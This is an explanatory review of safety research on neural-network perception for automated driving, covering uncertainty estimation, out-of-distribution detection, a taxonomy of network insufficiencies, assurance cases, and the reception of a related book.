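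This kind of calibration preserves the ranking of detections by confidence within each class. Engineers can therefore reach the same combinations of coverage and false alarms with the old values as with the new ones by using different thresholds. This supports Aravantinos and Schlicht's view that a fault detector doesn't need realistic numbers. A planner, however, benefits from the lower error.

Küppers and colleagues also tried calibration that accounts for an object's position and size. It can change how detections rank by confidence, though the effect on detection quality was small. They fitted their Cityscapes calibration on images from two German cities and tested it on images from a third. Because all the images come from the same dataset, the result may not hold for other countries, cameras or weather.

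Tobias Riedlinger, Marius Schubert, Karsten Kahl and Rottmann compare two ways to recognise unreliable detections. Output-based measures use what the detector produces, such as its boxes and confidence values. Gradient-based measures use how much a training step would change the network's parameters if its own prediction were the correct answer. A large change suggests that the prediction fits poorly with what the network has learned. Fingscheidt and colleagues report as the chapter's main finding that the two kinds of measure are uncorrelated, so combining them improves both detections and uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification and Resource-Demanding Computer Vision Applications of Deep Learning* (Burghoff, Chan and colleagues, 2022), from the Wuppertal group, describes both as additions that leave the detector's training unchanged.

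Unknown objects are harder because softmax values always add up to 100% over the known classes. A network that wasn't trained on sofas still classifies a sofa on the road as a car, a pedestrian or another known class. In the chapter *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022), Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues train a network to give all its classes equal probability on unfamiliar objects, which maximizes the entropy. They then use high entropy to detect such objects.

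This choice comes from information theory. An anomaly is improbable, so its information content, −log p, is high. The expected information of an image and its labels together is the sum of a term that depends on how improbable the image is and the entropy of the labels. Estimating the probability of a whole image is extremely difficult, but a segmentation network provides the label entropy directly. The same work also proves that what counts as an anomaly depends on how the data are encoded, because a suitable transformation can move any outlier to the centre of the data. A reference set of anomalies is therefore needed to determine what counts as one, and the detector may work less well on objects unlike those in the set.

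Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2021) introduced this approach in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, and Burghoff and colleagues report its results. It scored up to 26 percentage points higher than established methods, including dropout sampling, on a measure that combines precision with the share of unknown objects found. Together with meta classification, it reduced false alarms by 66% and the number of overlooked unknown objects by 50%, compared with the same kind of network without either technique. Performance on the known classes fell by at most 1%. Unlike in the pedestrian example, both kinds of error fell, because the training improved the uncertainty estimate instead of just moving a threshold.

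### Matching the estimate to its use

*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila, Schneider, Hüger, Schlicht, Wirtz and Wrobel, 2022) is broader than the 2020 paper. It distinguishes between using uncertainty for safety and using it to automate work, and proposes a five-step framework for choosing and testing an estimator based on an application's requirements.

Their examples show why one measure of quality is not enough. A factory may require that fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave the plant with a defect, and send uncertain cases to a human inspector. It needs only a threshold with a known rate of missed defects. A hospital may want a network to interpret a scan only when the network is 99.5% certain. This makes sense only if the 99.5% is accurate, so calibration matters too.

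The choice also depends on the source of the uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes from the data itself, such as a noisy image, and estimates computed directly from a network's output mostly address this kind. The rest comes from gaps in the training data, and researchers typically estimate it with dropout sampling or ensembles of networks. Sicking and colleagues recommend testing the estimates especially where the input begins to differ from the training data, and they mention measures that focus on the worst estimates instead of the average. Such tests could also supply evidence for an assurance case, the structured argument that a system is safe.

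Smith and Ferrie (2026) found no uncertainty estimator that works best everywhere. Their paper, *U-SEG*, tested 39 configurations on Cityscapes and a simulated dataset, using three versions of a modern segmentation network. It evaluated the estimates separately on detecting failures, detecting unknown objects and calibration. Combining several sampling methods helped mainly with calibration. When the task also included telling individual objects apart, a single run of the network was often the best failure detector. Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image was simple and often worked well.

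Smith and Ferrie also trained networks on one dataset and tested them on the other. Failure detection and calibration became much worse, although some methods still did better than a single run. This is direct evidence that coverage measured on familiar data may not hold elsewhere. Smith and Ferrie suggest that developers start with a single run in a non-critical setting.

Even a perfect detector helps only if the car reacts well. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulator in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* A driving program that controlled only its speed had to cover 150 metres as fast as possible behind cars that kept braking. The researchers sometimes deleted nearby cars from its view. One version of the program received a signal showing which cars were missing, in effect a fault detector that missed nothing and raised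 no false alarms. Another version learned under the same conditions without the signal.

The informed program kept a greater distance when a car ahead was invisible and closed the gap when its view was correct. In tests that mixed the different faults, it braked in 57% of its actions, against 70% for the uninformed program, and drove faster on average. But it completed only 33% of the 60 test runs, while the uninformed program, which drove cautiously all the time, completed 58%. The paper emphasises the more adaptive driving despite this lower completion rate. The reward encouraged speed, and the comparison involves only one selected program for each condition, so another reward or training run might produce a different result.

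## The safety argument and how the book was received

A safety argument has to trace how a network's error could lead to a car accident. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) describe how this could happen in highly automated driving (HAD) and list ways to prevent it. Timo Sämann worked for the car supplier Valeo, and the paper came out of the KI Absicherung project.

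### From cause to failure

The path starts with the causes of a network's weaknesses. Inherited causes come from the principles of current AI. The three authors accept these as given because in 2020 they expected little short-term success from research on fundamentally different approaches. Acquired causes arise during development, for example from poorly chosen training data or an unsuitable network design, so developers can address them.

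Both kinds of cause produce DNN insufficiencies, which are systematic weaknesses that stay hidden until a particular input triggers them. A triggered insufficiency causes an error, a measurable malfunction of the network such as an overlooked object, a false detection, a wrong position or a late output. A failure is a malfunction of the whole driving system, such as braking for no reason.

Suppose mud splashes onto a camera lens just as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The network learned only from images taken through clean lenses, which is an acquired cause of its lack of robustness. Nobody notices this weakness while the lens is clean. The muddy image triggers it, and the network does not detect the pedestrian. This error becomes a failure if the car drives on towards the person, but not if the pedestrian is walking away on the pavement or the radar detects them in time.

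Engineers can reduce the insufficiency by training the network on muddy images. They can also compare the camera's output with the radar's, which doesn't change the network but can keep its error from leading to a failure.

### Five insufficiencies

Sämann and colleagues sort the weaknesses into five categories, which they believe cover the field comprehensively.

| Lack of | Meaning | Examples |
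|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Accuracy falls when the input differs in kind from the training data | A network trained in European cities drives in Asia; a new car model has the camera at another angle |
| Robustness | Accuracy falls when something disturbs the input | Dust or insects on the lens, lost data packets, stickers designed to fool the network |
| Explainability | Nobody can say which features and rules led to a result | Engineers cannot check what the network takes to be a typical pedestrian |
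| Plausibility | The output is physically unlikely, or its confidence is misplaced | A pedestrian of impossible size; a false detection with high confidence |
| Efficiency | The network needs too much time, memory or computation | The car's computer has no room for a second, redundant network |

The categories are a useful checklist, but they mix different kinds of problems. A lack of robustness can make a network miss a pedestrian, while a lack of explainability cannot do so by itself but makes the reason harder to find. A pedestrian of impossible size is already an error rather than a weakness that could cause one. The first two categories are also closely related, since rainy weather belongs under generalization but raindrops on the sensor under robustness.

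### Mechanisms and metrics

The paper organizes its remedies, called safety mechanisms, by stage of development. When designing the system, engineers can combine several networks or add data from a laser scanner (lidar). When preparing the training data, they can include distorted images. During training, they can give more weight to pedestrians near the car's path, and afterwards they can calibrate the network's confidence.

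The next step is testing, where a heatmap can mark the parts of an image that influenced a network's result. This might show that the network recognises people by only one part of the body and would miss someone when that part is hidden. Formal verification is meant to prove mathematically that a network behaves safely for a whole range of inputs, but the methods of the time could not handle networks as large as those in use.

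Once the car is on the road, uncertainty estimates and detectors for unfamiliar input can prompt it to slow down. Maintenance deals with later changes, such as new sensors or new kinds of road user. A network may then have to learn an extra class without getting worse at the old ones, and the authors have no mechanism to recommend for this.

They also do not specify which mechanism helps against which insufficiency. A developer who discovers a lack of robustness therefore gets a list of options, and the only guidance on choosing among them is to measure the effect.

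For that purpose, Sämann and colleagues distinguish four kinds of metric. In the example of the muddy lens, they would work as follows:

- Prediction quality metrics compare the output with the correct answer, for instance by counting the pedestrians missed on muddy images.
- Efficiency metrics record the time and memory that the network and its mechanisms need, including any added detector for dirt.
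- Safety metrics draw on the network's internal workings. One might measure whether its uncertainty rises where mud covers the image.
- Data metrics assess the images themselves, such as how well they cover the kinds of dirt a car will meet.

The first two kinds were well established. The authors write that researchers had hardly studied safety metrics. The authors also knew of no solid way to measure how well a dataset covers the conditions in which a car will drive. Without such a measure, a low miss rate on the test images is weak evidence of a low miss rate on the road. They present their strategy as a first draft and warn that it is neither comprehensive nor ready for industrial use.

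### Two meanings of "safety mechanism"

Aravantinos and Schlicht use "safety mechanism" as ISO 26262 does, for a part of the finished system that detects and handles faults in operation. Sämann and colleagues use the term for anything that reduces an insufficiency. Adding muddy images to the training data is a safety mechanism by their definition but not by the standard's, because it doesn't detect faults while the car is operating.

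In the conference talk *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, Hüger (2021) reported that the KI Absicherung project was developing and evaluating about 80 mechanisms. His examples include training methods and ways of selecting data, so the figure is not a count of protective devices in a car.

Schlicht's two 2020 papers also differ on what can be called safe. In the paper with Aravantinos, he applied the term only to the whole car, but in the one with Sämann and Hüger, he equated reducing a network's insufficiencies with increasing safety.

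The two positions are compatible only if fewer errors lead to fewer failures, which is likely but not certain. Suppose better training cuts the number of overlooked pedestrians in a test from 200 to 100. If the 100 newly detected people are all on distant pavements, the network has improved but the car is no safer. The strategy paper's distinction between errors and failures allows for this case. Its title is therefore best read as a claim about one contribution to a car's safety, and engineers still have to test the whole system to confirm that contribution.

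### The same five in the survey chapter

The survey chapter reviews methods by technique, from choosing data to compressing networks. It too uses the term "safety mechanism" broadly, for any method that addresses a safety concern in a feasible way. According to the chapter, a safety argument will probably need many mechanisms because most target only one insufficiency.

In their closing discussion, they list the same five shortcomings as the strategy paper, in the same order, without citing a source. They cite the strategy paper in the introduction, but only as one of four works on safety argumentation.

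This is not necessarily a missing credit, because the list may well have been shared within the project. Sämann is one of the survey's 41 authors, and Schlicht's strategy paper acknowledges discussions with two others, Maram Akila and Stephanie Abrecht. In his talk, Hüger traced the project's list of safety concerns to three papers from 2020: the strategy paper, one by Willers and colleagues, and one by Schwalbe, Sämann and others. The book's chapter on assurance cites the same three for its account of DNN insufficiencies.

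The survey concludes that neither the methods it reviews nor their future versions will make a system safe by themselves, because nobody can fully quantify the real world in which a car drives. It calls for practical experience with the methods and for a safety argument that engineers test in many situations.

### Building an assurance case

In chapter 12 of the book edited by Fingscheidt and colleagues, Simon Burton, Christian Hellert, Hüger, Mock and Andreas Rohatschek describe how to construct that argument. Their assurance case starts from the claim "The system is safe because...". The next level sets safety goals for what the car must do to avoid each hazard. Engineers break these goals down into requirements for individual parts, including the network, and support each requirement with evidence. They can draw the result, along with its assumptions and justifications, as a tree in a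 standard notation.

The hard step is turning a goal into a requirement. "Detect a pedestrian on the road" does not specify who counts as a pedestrian, how far away they may be or how much of them must be visible. The authors use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what society expects and what engineers can specify.

The safety argument includes a contract that guarantees a certain performance from the network under stated assumptions. The example covers pedestrians in a city who are between 50 and 250 centimetres in size and 3 to 50 metres away. The network must detect every such pedestrian who is less than half hidden by other objects. The box it draws must be accurate to within 20 centimetres, and its confidence must be at least 70%. Someone mostly hidden behind a parked van falls outside the guarantee, so the rest of the system has to allow for that person.

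No network will meet such a contract every time. ISO 21448 therefore requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each hazard, but developers choose the numbers. As an example, Burton and colleagues suggest a "remaining accuracy rate" of 95%, meaning that the network makes a correct detection with confidence above 70% for 95% of inputs. The remaining errors would have to be spread equally over all scenarios.

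The second condition is as important as the first. With 1,000 test inputs, a rate of 95% allows 50 misses. If 100 of the inputs were night images and 40 of the misses were among them, the network would fail on 40% of the night images and still reach 95% overall.

A miss rate of 5% would be unacceptable if the car relied on this network alone. The example assumes that another component checks the detections over time and compares them with radar and lidar, so that the network and this component rarely miss the same person. The criterion is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that their errors are not strongly correlated.

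The chapter sorts the evidence for an assurance case into four categories.

| Evidence about | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining failure rates | Share of pedestrians missed in a test | Too few test images to represent every situation |
| Insufficiencies | Performance on images with added rain, noise or blur | Engineers must work out which disturbances to test |
| Measures taken during design | Analysis of where the network performs badly | The effect on performance is often hard to measure directly |
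| Measures taken in operation | A detector for unfamiliar input | The detector needs adequate training and test data of its own |

One example shows what design-time analysis can add to an average score. The authors plotted the height of each pedestrian in an image against how well the network had detected them. Taller figures generally scored better, but some tall ones scored badly, and several of those images showed people on bicycles. This suggests a specific weakness that engineers can test for and perhaps correct with more training images, though it doesn't prove that the network is bad at recognising cyclists.

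Machine learning specialists and safety engineers rarely have all the knowledge this work requires, so the chapter proposes small teams with four roles. A method developer builds a measure against an insufficiency, a data engineer supplies suitable images, a test engineer designs a test of the measure's effect, and a safety engineer checks whether the result is valid evidence. If the measure doesn't work well enough, the team combines it with others or tries a new one.

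Burton and colleagues believe that a convincing assurance case is possible if the system's design explicitly allows for the network's insufficiencies and engineers can determine the remaining failure rate with enough confidence. The second condition is hard to meet because they consider direct testing unlikely to give a statistically meaningful estimate. Other kinds of evidence are therefore needed, but the chapter leaves open how to combine and weigh them, and what level of risk society and the law would accept. It explains how to build an assurance case but does not present a finished one for a particular car.

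### How the book was received

The most prominent praise for the book comes from its own foreword, by Mohan Trivedi, an engineering professor at the University of California, San Diego, who has worked on intelligent vehicles for decades. The editors sent him an advance copy of the book and invited him to write the foreword. He calls it "a very important book" and praises its emphasis on safety, which he says earlier research on automated driving sometimes lacked. He also warns that excitement about the field can lead people to overlook unsolved technical problems. His opinion is informed, but an invited foreword is not an independent review, and no such review seems to have been published.

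The available counts suggest that the book by Fingscheidt and colleagues has received modest attention. The tracking service Altmetric has listed 25 citations, 44 readers on the reference manager Mendeley and mentions by ten users of X. These counts do not measure the book's quality or show whether car makers use its methods.

Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues (2022) searched almost 15,000 publications from 2015 to 2021 for their survey *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, which mentions neither the book nor the strategy paper. The book, published in 2022, came out too late for their search, but the strategy paper was early enough to be included. They do cite the paper by Schwalbe, Sämann and others on structuring a safety argument, so they knew of this line of work.

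The most detailed response, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), comes from people close to the project. All four work for Bosch, and two of them, Abrecht and Matthias Woehrle, also co-wrote the survey chapter. They say the book focuses on remedies, whereas they aim to describe the problems first. They expand the nine safety concerns of Willers and colleagues to fourteen, in four groups: the open world, the data, the network, and the way engineers evaluate it.

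This leads them to two disagreements with the strategy paper. Its five insufficiencies are properties that a network lacks, whereas Abrecht and colleagues want to identify the sources of the problems, including those outside the network. For example, when electric scooters appeared on the streets, many datasets did not contain them, and a network would generally have classified their riders as pedestrians. In the strategy paper's terms, this would be a lack of generalization. Abrecht and colleagues attribute it to a changing world, which means engineers must keep watching the roads after the car is on sale.

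They also reject efficiency as a separate category. They argue that a late answer can have the same consequences as a wrong one, so engineers should test speed along with other properties relevant to safety. This changes the classification more than the practice, since both papers recommend measuring speed. Treating efficiency separately has the advantage of drawing attention to the computing power that redundant networks and monitors use.

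Abrecht and colleagues write that the concept of safety concerns has inspired standards, including ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that was then in preparation. If so, the credit belongs mainly to the paper by Willers and colleagues that introduced the concept, and only indirectly to the strategy paper or the book. Abrecht and one of her co-authors also co-wrote the Willers paper, so the claim comes partly from people who introduced the concept.

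Burton has continued to work on the problem his chapter left open. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, he and Herd examine uncertainty in the assurance process. They note that many regard demonstrating the safety of machine learning as one of the hardest obstacles to its wide use in systems where errors can injure people.
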